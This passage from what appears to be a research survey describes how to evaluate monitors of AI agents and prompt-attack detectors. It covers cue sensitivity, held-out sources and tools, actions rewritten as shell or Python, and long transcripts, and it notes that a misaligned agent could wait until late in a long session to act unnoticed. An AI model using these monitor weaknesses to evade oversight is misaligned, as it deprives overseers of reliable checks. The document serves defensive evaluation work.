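A high score at this level shows that the benchmark's construction left a pattern in the labels, but not that a monitor uses the pattern or even could. In the AgentHarm part of TS-Bench, the subset a step comes from determines all 731 labels, but a monitor may not receive the subset's name. In LinuxArena, the Claude Opus 4.6 monitor does more than measure length. Among trajectories with commands of similar length, its AUC was .896, compared with .607 for length itself. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest trajectories, length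 alone catches 23% of attacks, about half as many as the monitor.

### Whether decisions go with the cue

The second level compares how often a monitor blocks with and without the cue, within a set of otherwise similar cases:

$$\Delta_{\text{assoc}} = P(\text{block} \mid \text{cue present}) - P(\text{block} \mid \text{cue absent})$$

Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared how often seven monitors blocked safe AgentDojo steps with and without the marker. Every block of a safe step is a false alarm. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 239 of the 321 safe steps with the marker and 2 of the 547 without it, a gap of 74 percentage points. The gap was 10.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and between 3.6 and 5.6 points for the other five monitors, including TS-Guard.

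A gap of 74 points is only a reason to test the cue further, because the two sets of steps differ in more than the marker. Safe steps with the marker have an injected instruction in their history, and a cautious monitor might become stricter after reading that instruction, whatever tags surround it. The steps also come from different requests and have different arguments.

### Changing only the cue

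At the third level, the evaluator edits the cue and leaves the rest of the case alone. If a monitor always gives the same answer to the same input, the evaluator can count how many decisions change. Many language models do not, so this count would include changes that have nothing to do with the edit. For these models, Demirkiran and Ernstberger estimate the average change in the probability of a block:

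$$\Delta_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{P\big[g(T(x_i))=1\big] - P\big[g(x_i)=1\big]\Big\}$$

Here $x_i$ is the original case, $T(x_i)$ is the edited one, and $g = 1$ means that the monitor blocks.

They chose 64 steps that contain the marker, eight safe and eight unsafe from each AgentDojo domain, before running any monitor on the edited versions. One version changed the tags from INFORMATION to UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT and kept the text between them. Another replaced each tool's name throughout the record with an opaque code but kept the tool's description. A third combined the two edits. The last was a placebo that changed only the spacing and line breaks of the data format, to measure how much the decisions vary when nothing relevant has changed.

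Haiku judged the original and the four edited versions of each of the 64 steps three times, for a total of $64 \times 5 \times 3 = 960$ calls. The calls alternated between versions, so a change in the hosted model during the experiment would have affected all versions. Luna later went through the same test. In the table, the shares of safe steps are derived from Haiku's published accuracy, and the changes are in percentage points over all 64 steps.

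| Version | Safe steps Haiku blocked | Change in Haiku's blocking (95% range) | Change in Luna's blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | | |
| Rewritten marker | 36% | −8.33 (−15.05 to −2.49) | 0.00 |
| Opaque tool names | 76% | +11.46 (+2.69 to +20.59) | +1.04 |
| Placebo | 50% | −1.56 (−6.78 to +2.78) | +1.04 |

Relative to the placebo, the rewritten marker lowers Haiku's blocking by 6.8 points and the opaque names raise it by 13.0 points. Neither 95% range includes zero. The effects largely cancel when both edits are made together.

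Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so only its false alarms changed. The change in accuracy over all 64 steps is therefore half the change on the safe steps. Renaming a tag cut Haiku's false alarms by almost a third, and hiding the tool names raised them by more than 40%. A developer could report an accuracy of 62%, 73% or 82% for Haiku on these steps, depending on how the tags and tool names appeared in the record.

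Luna's decisions hardly changed, so most of its earlier 10.5-point gap probably came from something other than the tag's spelling. The repeated calls matter because one call on the original and one on an edited version disagree on 6% to 7% of steps, and two calls on identical input disagree about as often. For TS-Guard, Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a compressed copy that always gives the same answer to the same input. Its decision changed on 3 of 64 steps after the marker edit and on 3 of 63 after the renaming.

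These results apply only to the edits and monitors tested. Demirkiran and Ernstberger picked Haiku because its gap was the largest, so its result does not show how common such sensitivity is. The edits may also have changed more than a superficial cue. The new tag warns more explicitly that the text is untrusted, and hiding a tool's name can remove useful information about what the tool does. No blinded reviewer checked that the labels still applied after the edits.

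### Cues that carry safety information

Demirkiran and Ernstberger do not conclude that the benchmarks are broken, because a marker around outside text shows where the text came from, and a monitor should take that into account. Arp and colleagues likewise note that a correlation can be spurious in one setting and a valid signal in another. They advise developers to define the system's objective and then check whether what the system has learned fits it.

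A cue in a benchmark helps a monitor in deployment only if it also appears there and still accompanies unsafe actions. Agent Security Bench, the largest source of TS-Bench steps, has 400 attack tools and 20 ordinary ones. According to Mou and colleagues, about half of the attack tools in their data have openly malicious names and descriptions. A monitor that recognises these would be useful if someone planted such a tool. But at a company whose agents use only its own tools, attacks would have to work through ordinary tools with harmful arguments, as they do in AgentDojo. A high score on openly malicious tools is weak evidence that a monitor would catch those attacks.

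Even a legitimate cue can leave a gap in the test. All 352 unsafe AgentDojo steps contain the marker, so testing on them can't measure how many attacks a monitor would miss if the marker were absent.

### A procedure for benchmark authors

Crude baselines should come first because they take almost no effort to run. An author can score a rule that blocks everything, a lookup of tool names, the length of the commands, the number of actions, and any phrase that the attack templates share. In one part of LinuxArena, the number of actions predicted the label with an AUC of .947, compared with .905 for command length.

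Without such baselines, it can go unnoticed that a simple rule does better than a complex detector. Arp and colleagues give an example from intrusion detection. On a recorded attack, Kitsune, a detector built from 13 small neural networks, had an AUC of .968, while a rule that only counted network packets over ten-second windows had an AUC of .998. A benchmark's author should publish the baselines next to the monitors' scores. If a cue predicts the label well, the author can add safe cases that contain it and unsafe cases that lack it.

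The next step is to write matched cases, which are identical except for the fact that makes one of them unsafe. A cue that both cases share cannot help a monitor tell them apart. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 such scenarios. Each places one operation, such as a refund, in two contexts where it is permitted and two where it is forbidden, for example because someone has revoked the permission. A monitor that always blocks or always allows gets half of the contexts wrong. Three security experts independently labelled the 200 contexts, and all three agreed on 186.

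Two of the eight monitors made no errors on the 160 test cases, which were split evenly between permitted and forbidden operations. But Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, allowed all 80 permitted operations and 72 of the forbidden ones. Another monitor, based on Qwen3.5-9B, blocked every forbidden operation but allowed only 10 of the permitted ones. The software often could not read this monitor's answer and blocked by default, including for 58 of the forbidden operations. When the model was forced to answer in a valid format, it allowed 71 permitted operations and still blocked every forbidden one. A test with only forbidden operations would have given both versions of this monitor a perfect score.

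Monitors can also do well on a large test set but badly on matched cases. The best system that Hu and colleagues built combines the decision scores of two fine-tuned models to choose whether to execute an action, ask the user or block it. Its balanced accuracy was 96% on 3,000 test cases. But on 30 matched triplets, each with one case to execute, one to ask about and one to block, it got all three right only 9% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning had a balanced accuracy of 83% but got all three right in 73% of the triplets.

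An existing benchmark may already contain matched cases, in which steps with the same tool and arguments have different labels. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups of these among the AgentHarm steps. TS-Guard's average risk score was higher for the unsafe steps than for the safe ones in 11 groups and equal in the other five, so TS-Guard must use information beyond the tool call.

Edits come last because they take the most care. The placebo should resemble the edit as closely as possible. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models and filters meant to resist prompt injection by inserting into harmless prompts either a word common in attacks, such as "sudo", or an unrelated technical term of similar length. A single attack word raised false refusals by up to 50%, while the control term did not. Position also had a large effect.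 With one defence, Llama 3 refused 6% of harmless questions that came first in a prompt and 90% of those that came second. Without the defence, it refused 0.5% and 4%.

An edit that does change the label is also useful as a standard of comparison. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test a score that measures whether an action depends more on the user's request or on text from tools. In one example, a user asks for a transfer to Alice. Her account number appears either in the request or in the result of a bank lookup, but the transfer is the same either way. Moving the required value from the request to the tool result made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, this harmless edit changed the score more than replacing the action with an unauthorised one, such as a transfer to someone else. A threshold that flagged none of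 the authorised actions caught only 25% or 38% of the unauthorised ones, depending on which model computed the score.

An author can run the paired test in five steps.

1. Choose equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases from each domain before running any monitor on edited versions. In Haiku's test, 64 cases gave a 95% range about 13 points wide for the marker edit. Halving that width would take roughly 250 cases.
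2. Write three edited versions of each case. Change only the cue in the first, make an irrelevant change of similar size in the second, and change whether the action is authorised in the third.
3. Ask reviewers who do not know which version is which to label them all. Discard any case in which the cue edit or the placebo changed the label.
4. Run the original and every edited version several times, in shuffled order, and record answers that the software cannot read separately from real blocks.
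5. Subtract the placebo's effect from the cue's effect, and calculate the 95% range by resampling whole scenarios. Report the result for safe and unsafe cases separately, next to the effect of changing the authorisation.

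## Holding out whole sources, domains, tools and agents

Cues shared by the cases in a benchmark stop helping a monitor when the test cases come from somewhere else. A developer can measure how much a monitor depends on such cues by keeping a whole source out of development and testing on it. A source is all the data from one origin, such as a benchmark, a company's logs or one team's collection of attacks.

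### Leaving out one source at a time

A leave-one-source-out test repeats this for every source. Given sources $D_1, \dots, D_K$, the developer trains a monitor with score $s_{-k}$ on all of them except $D_k$, chooses the threshold $\tau_{-k}$ on the same remaining sources, and measures the miss rate and the false-positive rate on $D_k$:

$$m_k = P_{D_k}\big(s_{-k}(x) \le \tau_{-k} \mid x \text{ unsafe}\big), \qquad f_k = P_{D_k}\big(s_{-k}(x) > \tau_{-k} \mid x \text{ safe}\big)$$

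For each source, the work goes as follows.

1. Delete training cases that are near-copies of cases in $D_k$.
2. Put $D_k$ away. Nobody reads it, tunes on it or computes features from it.
3. Divide the remaining sources into a training part and a smaller threshold part, using a group split.
4. Train the monitor, then set the threshold on the safe cases in the threshold part, for instance so that it blocks 0.5% of them. Freeze both.
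5. Run the monitor once on $D_k$ and record $m_k$ and $f_k$.

The developer then repeats the process with a new untrained monitor, holding out the next source. The developer should publish all $K$ results, because an average can hide a source on which the monitor fails. The deployed monitor is usually trained on all $K$ sources, so the test estimates how well monitors built this way perform on a new source.

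Step 4 uses separate cases because a monitor tends to be overconfident about cases it was trained on. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. One detector, a small neural network, then caught only 68% of new attacks from the same benchmark.

Prompted monitors need a different routine because developers can't forget the sources they've already seen when they write a new prompt. They can set aside one or two sources before writing the first prompt, or, for each test source, have colleagues who haven't seen it write a version of the prompt.

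### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran this test on detectors of malicious prompts, which are closely related to action monitors but read a model's input instead of the action it is about to take. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 public datasets and included requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules), instructions hidden in emails and tool results, and ordinary questions. The detector was a logistic regression on the internal activations of a language model. Fomin merged two datasets that shared a system prompt, which left 17 to hold out.

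With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was .996 in five-fold cross-validation but .912 when whole datasets were held out. This means the chance that a random malicious prompt scores below a random harmless one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Cross-validation also ranked the models badly. The small Qwen-3.5-2B scored slightly higher than Llama in cross-validation (.998) but much lower with datasets held out (.829).

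Six of the datasets have official test splits, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a dataset used in training with accuracy on a dataset held out of training. The two accuracy figures come from different samples of each dataset.

| Dataset | Main content | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions | 94.5% | 69.1% |
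| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary company email | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The third column does not predict which datasets lose 25 points and which lose only one. The result for a given dataset also depends on which model's activations the detector reads. On InjecAgent, which hides instructions in tool results, the detector caught 98.9% of attacks when it read Llama's activations and none when it read Qwen-3.5-2B's.

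One likely reason for the gap is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Fomin tried seven standard corrections, such as giving small datasets more weight or training the detector to use features that don't identify the dataset. They changed held-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst correction removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. This raised accuracy on one collection of email attacks by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34, so some of the removed information was apparently also needed to recognise attacks. Deleting individual features that looked like shortcuts hardly changed the AUC, and Fomin does not claim that those shortcuts cause the gap.

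Other comparisons of detectors also change on new sources. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) tested several methods for reading a model's activations on seven safety benchmarks. A method with carefully fitted boundaries beat one that only compares class averages when all seven were in training, but the two tied at .889 on held-out benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a larger change among ready-made prompt filters. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on public benchmarks, 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on newly written prompts, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. The new prompts may have been harder, but that alone would not explain why one filter lost so much more than the other.

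### Sources that are all safe or all unsafe

Six of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. When such datasets are in the training data, a detector can predict the label by recognising the dataset. When one of them is the held-out source, the test can measure recall or the false positive rate, but not both. Recall on the malicious datasets ranged from 43% to 99%, and the false positive rate on the harmless ones ranged from 0.4% to 17%.

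Pooling the held-out predictions, as Fomin did to get the .912 AUC, gives both error rates. But the pooled AUC then includes comparisons across datasets, such as a request for bomb-making instructions against an Enron email, with scores from detectors trained on different data. Many of these pairs are easier to separate than the ones a monitor faces in deployment. Among the six datasets with both kinds of prompt, the AUC within a single held-out dataset ranged from .655 to .994.

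One-sided datasets do not account for the whole gap. Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points when Fomin held out each of five mixed datasets, not counting one that is 95% malicious.

The best remedy is to collect both safe and unsafe cases from each source. AgentHarm does this by pairing its harmful tasks with benign counterparts, and a developer with only safe logs can insert unsafe actions into some of those sessions. If neither is possible, the developer can hold out an unsafe source together with a safe one and report the miss rate and false-alarm rate at a single threshold fixed in advance. The two sources will still differ in format and style, so a good result on them is weaker evidence than one on a source that contains both safe and unsafe cases.

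The threshold deserves as much attention as the AUC. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from .01 on some of Fomin's datasets to .73 on another. A developer who picked a new threshold for each held-out source would hide this variation.

### Which conditions to hold out

Two sources usually differ in many ways, so a developer cannot tell from a low score on a held-out source what went wrong. Holding out one condition at a time makes the cause easier to identify. The conditions worth testing are those likely to change during the forecast period.

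| Condition | Change in deployment that it stands for | A way to hold it out |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Another department starts using the agent | Develop on email and coding tasks, test on banking |
| Tool family | The company connects a new service | Remove every case with a payment tool from development |
| Agent model | The provider replaces the model behind the agent | Leave out all trajectories from one model |
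| Software around the agent | The company changes agent products, or an update alters prompts or logs | Record the same tasks in a second product |
| Trajectory length | Agents take on longer jobs | Develop on short sessions, test on long ones |
| Action format | The agent writes code instead of separate tool calls | Rewrite the test actions as code |

Holding out later periods combines several of these changes, because models, tools and tasks all change over time.

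#### Domains and tools

Abbasi and colleagues tested new tools most directly. They trained detectors of hijacked agents on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic trajectories from five domains, and defined tool coverage as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{test calls to tools that occur in the training data}}{\text{all test calls}}.$$

They then lowered $\kappa$ by hiding tool names at test time, leaving the tasks and the threshold as they were.

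| What the detector uses | AUC, all tools known | AUC, no tools known | False positives, all known | False positives, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only, such as the number of steps | .830 | .830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and counts of each tool | .879 | .787 | 19% | 66% |
| Behaviour and the order of tools (neural network) | .936 | .674 | 4.5% | 74% |

The neural network is the best of the three with familiar tools but the worst with unfamiliar ones. The ranking starts to change when somewhere between a quarter and half of the calls go to new tools. The network does badly on these because its code for "unknown tool" never appeared in the training trajectories, so it never learned a useful meaning for that code. Replacing 20% of the tool names with "unknown" during training raised the AUC without known tools to .794 and kept false positives between 5% and 7% throughout. The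 tool-name lookup that collapsed when its evaluators held out an AgentDojo domain had a similar weakness.

Holding out tasks while keeping the same tools made no clear difference to the detectors' performance. Holding out a whole domain with all its tools cut the network's AUC from above .91 to between .64 and .74, a drop that a developer who held out only tasks would have missed.

A detector can also still rank steps well in a new domain but perform poorly at its fixed threshold. One of the detectors converts each step's text into an embedding, so it can process tool names it hasn't seen before. Its AUC stayed above .90 in every held-out domain. But at the frozen threshold, false positives rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three domains, and recall fell from 80% to 35% and 62% in the other two.

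Abbasi and colleagues then held out the whole benchmark, training on AgentDrift and testing on recorded AgentDojo runs. Every trained detector performed at chance, with an AUC between .47 and .52. To check whether AgentDojo was too hard, they trained the same kinds of detector on some AgentDojo tasks and tested them on others. These detectors had AUCs between .74 and .996, so the recordings contain enough information to detect the attacks. Any developer who reports a failure on a new source should run this control.

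AlignmentCheck, a prompted monitor from Meta that checks whether each action serves the user's request, reached .930 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so this score may be somewhat inflated. The monitor's false-positive rate also varied widely between the benchmarks. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 with its built-in decision rule, it flagged 3.8% of benign AgentDojo runs and 31% of the safe AgentDrift trajectories, about a quarter of which had been designed to look suspicious.

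AgentDrift is an extreme case because its domains share no tools. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one AgentDojo environment at a time, the detector that counts tools did not consistently perform worse than the one that ignores them.

A monitor can lose very little accuracy on a domain held out of its training. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, trained a small monitor to decide whether a web agent had broken a written policy, such as a ban on deleting anything without confirmation. Accuracy averaged 93.3% on the four domains in training and 90.8% on the held-out fifth. But all the trajectories came from one agent working in one collection of simulated websites, one model drafted the policies, and another supplied most of the labels. The result is good evidence that the monitor can move from a shopping site to a map site under those conditions,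 but little evidence of how it would perform with a different agent or labelling process.

#### Agent models and the software around them

In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) tested whether backdoor detectors still work when the agent's model changes. Backdoors are hidden flaws that make an agent misbehave when a certain trigger appears. Sanna recorded 1,198 runs with six models, with a backdoor in half of the runs, and trained one detector per model on features such as timing, tool order and the size of results. The detectors were right 92.7% of the time on the model they were trained on and 49.2% of the time on the other five, no better than guessing.

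A detector trained on runs from all six models reached 89.8%, but no model was held out, so the figure does not show that the detector would work on a seventh. The missing experiment is to train on five models and test on the sixth. This would be closer to practice than training on a single model, since a developer who expects to change models can collect runs from several. The cause of the failure is also uncertain. Sanna found that timing features varied most between models, but each model ran on its provider's own hardware, so the detectors may partly have learned how fast the servers were.

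Software around the agent can change a monitor's input without anyone noticing. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues matched each tool call to its result by the call's identifier. Gemini runs leave that identifier empty and some GPT runs reuse it, so the detectors received results that belonged to other steps. The same fault could occur when a developer moves a monitor to a new agent product, and the developer would see only a worse score. Reading a few dozen of the monitor's inputs from the new product takes an hour and can reveal the fault before the test.

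Most teams can also run a small test on a separate agent workflow. *StepGuard* hand-labelled 100 recorded runs from an NVIDIA dataset not used in training. The monitor caught 44 of 50 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 12 of 50 safe ones. With so few runs, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%, but even 14% would be too high to block on every flag in ordinary work.

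### The same action written as code

Most monitors are trained on separate, neatly formatted tool calls, but coding agents often put their actions inside a Python script or shell command. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested whether monitors' verdicts stay the same when only this format changes.

The experiment used 1,220 AgentDojo steps and 718 AgentHarm steps from TS-Bench. A program rewrote each action as a Python call and as a shell command. For example, a bank transfer became a line of Python that called the transfer function with the same recipient and amount. The program then translated each version back and kept it only if the tool and arguments matched the original exactly, so the labels still applied. It left the user's request and the history unchanged.

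Two placebos measured changes that the rewriting did not cause. One added a space after the action. The other added a Python tool to the list of available tools but left the action unchanged. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran eleven monitors, one of them a control version of Gemini 3.8 Flash that did not see the user's request. The table gives the AgentDojo results for the other ten, with changes in percentage points.

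| Monitor | False positives, original format | Change as Python | Change as shell | Change in recall as shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Specialised monitors* | | | | |
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| *General-purpose models* | | | | |
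| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

Four of the five specialised monitors wrongly blocked safe actions more often when those actions were shell commands, with increases of 21 to 47 percentage points. For the two frontier models, Gemini and Claude, neither error rate changed by more than 3.4 points on either benchmark.

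TS-Guard is the clearest case because it started from a good score. In the new format, it blocked 196 safe steps that it had allowed in the original, which raised its false-positive rate from 8% to 29%. It also caught slightly more unsafe steps, but its balanced accuracy fell from .903 to .829, so a stricter threshold alone would not explain the change. Familiarity with a source evidently did not protect it against a new format, since its false-positive rate rose by 38 percentage points on Agent Security Bench, whose other domains supplied part of its training data.

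The results for Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent are weaker evidence because these monitors were built to judge plans or whole trajectories and did badly on these steps even in the original format. Of the two specialised monitors designed for single steps, TS-Guard's results changed a lot with the format, while StepGuard's barely changed. StepGuard's training data includes different actions in the same context, which may have taught it to ignore the format, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger say five monitors are too few to show which property matters.

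A parser of about forty lines fully solves the problem for these rewritings by turning the Python or shell version back into the original call before the monitor reads it. This works because each rewriting contains exactly one call with fixed arguments. If an agent writes a loop that pays everyone listed in a file, there is no single call to recover. The steadiness of the frontier models has also been shown only for single calls, and scripts with loops and variables would be a harder test.

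Demirkiran and Ernstberger also deleted the agent's explanation of its action, which raised AgentDoG's false positive rate on AgentDojo by 12 points and lowered Claude's by 3. A deployer whose monitor never receives these explanations, as with auto mode, should remove them from the test cases too.

### Longer trajectories

Martin and Roger note in *Classifier Context Rot* that coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely contain any longer than 100,000. They tested frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, on coding sessions in which the agent takes a subtly dangerous action. The models missed the action more often in longer transcripts, so a miss rate measured on short sessions will tend to be too low for long ones. Martin and Roger point out that a misaligned agent could exploit this by waiting until late in a session to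 act.

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, found trouble at much shorter lengths. They started from a task in which an agent reads a user's emails and pays her debts to friends, and lengthened the record to more than 50,000 tokens. In the malicious versions, the agent did something like paying an address with one letter changed or splitting a forbidden payment into three. Monitors scored each record from 1 to 5 for suspicion. The measure was the difference between the average scores for malicious and benign versions:

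$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{malicious}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}$$

For a monitor running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, $\Delta$ fell to about zero in the longest records. The monitor rated harmless records about as suspicious as malicious ones, which changing the threshold cannot fix. $\Delta$ stayed above 1.5 for most types of violation when one model extracted the relevant facts into a short ledger and another judged only the ledger.

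Length may not be the only cause, because for several violations the added emails and file searches also changed the mix of tools a lot. But the mix hardly changed for the split payments, and the difference shrank there too. All the records come from one banking task, so the length at which the monitor failed probably does not apply to coding sessions.

Monitors differ in how well they handle long sessions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions lengthened from 2 to 64 turns. Two that were almost perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop. The average over all seven fell smoothly with length, but no individual monitor's performance followed that pattern.

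A developer can test this by placing the same unsafe action in sessions of several lengths, up to the longest expected in deployment. The steps added for length should be ordinary ones from the same project, so that the mix of tools stays the same, and the action should appear early in some sessions and late in others. The test should keep the threshold that the developer set on short sessions. It should measure both misses and false alarms, because the two studies suggest that long records can cause misses in one monitor and false alarms in another.

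### How far a held-out result reaches

Accuracy on a held-out source predicts accuracy on future sources only if they resemble the ones collected. Fomin's datasets include two sets of plainly harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. When Fomin held out one of them at a time, accuracy on the two together was 71%. When Fomin held out all harmful requests, it was 45%, so training on each set had improved accuracy on the other. For hidden instructions, holding out the whole category made almost no difference. If several sources share a method or an author, the developer should also hold them out together.

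The number of sources limits precision more than the number of cases. Fomin's six all-malicious datasets contain about 23,000 prompts, yet they provide only six values for recall on a new source: 43%, 56%, 71%, 79%, 91% and 99%. With mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$ over $K$ sources, a 95% interval for the average recall is

$$\bar r \pm t_{K-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}} = 73\% \pm 2.57 \times \frac{21\%}{\sqrt{6}},$$

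or roughly 51% to 95%. A deployer usually wants to know about one particular new source, for which $s/\sqrt{K}$ becomes $s\sqrt{1+1/K}$. The interval then runs from about 14% to 100%, which is close to no forecast at all. The formula also treats the six datasets as random draws from everything a monitor might meet, although developers tend to collect whatever is public and easy to use.

Searching the results for the monitor's weakest point adds another source of error. Suppose a monitor misses 15% of unsafe actions of every kind, and a developer divides the test into 20 slices with 50 unsafe actions each. The worst slice will show a miss rate of about 25% by chance alone. The developer might then spend weeks fixing a weakness that does not exist, or publish it as the monitor's worst case.

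Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, guard against this by splitting the tasks in two. They search the first half for the kind of task on which a system does worst and describe that kind using only facts known before a run, such as the tools required. They freeze the description before looking at the results on the second half. They tried this with 80 tasks and several ways of running an agent. Adding a planner and a verifier to one model raised its success rate by 3.75 points on the first 40 tasks but did not raise it on the other 40. None of the weaknesses they found was stable enough to report.

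Forty tasks are too few to confirm most real weaknesses either. Xu and colleagues planted a weakness in a simulation with 200 tasks, and the procedure found and confirmed it 65% of the time. Rerunning the same tasks with new random seeds does not replace new tasks. A developer who suspects a monitor is weak on, say, database commands should therefore write new scenarios with such commands and measure the miss rate on those.

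## Testing forward in time

In deployment, a monitor judges only actions that happen after it was built. A test on a held-out source ignores this order, and a random split breaks it. Suppose attackers discover a new trick in June, and in December a developer splits the year's logs at random, with 80% for training. About 80% of the cases that use the trick go into training, so the monitor recognises the rest, including those from June. A monitor built in May would have had no examples of the trick to learn from. Training a monitor on information that nobody had when the test case occurred is called temporal leakage. A group split by scenario does not rule it out, because unrelated scenarios can share the trick.

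### Three constraints from malware research

Malware researchers ran into this problem early because malicious programs come in families. Cross-validation puts at least one member of nearly every family in the training set, but a deployed detector must keep handling families that first appeared after it was trained. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) sets three constraints for a realistic test.

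1. Every training case is older than every test case.
2. Within each test period, the safe and the malicious cases come from the same dates.
3. The share of malicious cases in the test is close to their share in the wild.

The second constraint is the easiest to overlook. If the harmless apps are newer than the malicious ones, a detector can score well by recognising functions that Android added recently. A monitor can use the same kind of shortcut if a team combines this month's safe agent logs with attacks recorded a year ago, because the attack logs will have older tool names and come from an older agent.

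The third constraint matters only for measures that depend on the base rate, such as F1. A team that reports the miss rate and the false-positive rate does not need to meet it.

Pendlebury and colleagues applied the constraints to two Android malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. For the forward test, they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. The table gives F1 scores for training and test sets with the same share of malware. The last row follows from the formula for F1.

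| Detector | 10% malware, cross-validation | 10% malware, forward test | 90% malware, cross-validation | 90% malware, forward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | .91 | .58 | .98 | .94 |
| MaMaDroid | .83 | .32 | .97 | .96 |
| Flag every app | .18 | .18 | .95 | .95 |

When 10% of the test set is malware, which is a realistic share, the change of split cuts MaMaDroid's F1 by more than half. When 90% is malware, the same change lowers it by one point, because a detector that flags everything already scores .95. The paper that introduced MaMaDroid reported an F1 of up to .99 on a test set that was 86% malware.

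Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. DREBIN scored .85 in cross-validation and averaged about .50 over the four years after its training data. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, fell from .84 to .49. Breaking the second constraint changed the results unpredictably, raising DREBIN's F1 from .58 to .77 on the 2018 paper's data but lowering it from .47 to .30 on the larger set.

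Other detectors decay far more slowly. Kan and colleagues found an average F1 of .80 over 21 months for Windows programs and .97 over ten weeks for PDF files. In *AsmRAG* (2026), three newer malware detectors lost between 1.7 and 4.3 points of F1 over about 18 months. A developer can't assume that an action monitor will decay at any of these rates and has to measure its decay.

### Area under time

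To compare detectors that decay at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues compute the area under time (AUT). With $f_k$ for the detector's score in test period $k$, and $N$ periods of equal length,

$$\text{AUT}(f, N) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k + f_{k+1}}{2}.$$

This is the average height of the performance curve, and a perfect detector has an AUT of 1. Suppose monitor A catches 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of unsafe actions in five successive months. Its AUT for recall is

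$$\frac{.85 + .75 + .65 + .55}{4} = .70.$$

Monitor B catches 70% every month and also has an AUT of .70. A team that will replace its monitor after two months should choose A, while one that will keep it for a year should probably choose B. Developers should therefore publish the monthly curve next to the AUT. DREBIN and DeepDrebin are a real example. They nearly tie over four years, but DREBIN scores .72 to DeepDrebin's .69 in the first year and .51 to DeepDrebin's .55 in the second.

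An action monitor also needs a false positive curve alongside its recall curve. If the monitor's scores drift upwards, it will catch more unsafe actions at a fixed threshold and its AUT for recall will rise, but it will also block more ordinary work.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, ran a forward test on language-model prompts. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries dated from February to December 2023. The benign queries come from real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from internet forums and similar sites, and the researchers checked these by hand.

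They simulated the other 3,000 using archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks from a pool of 76. Half of the draws favoured the jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. They added a different harmful request to each.

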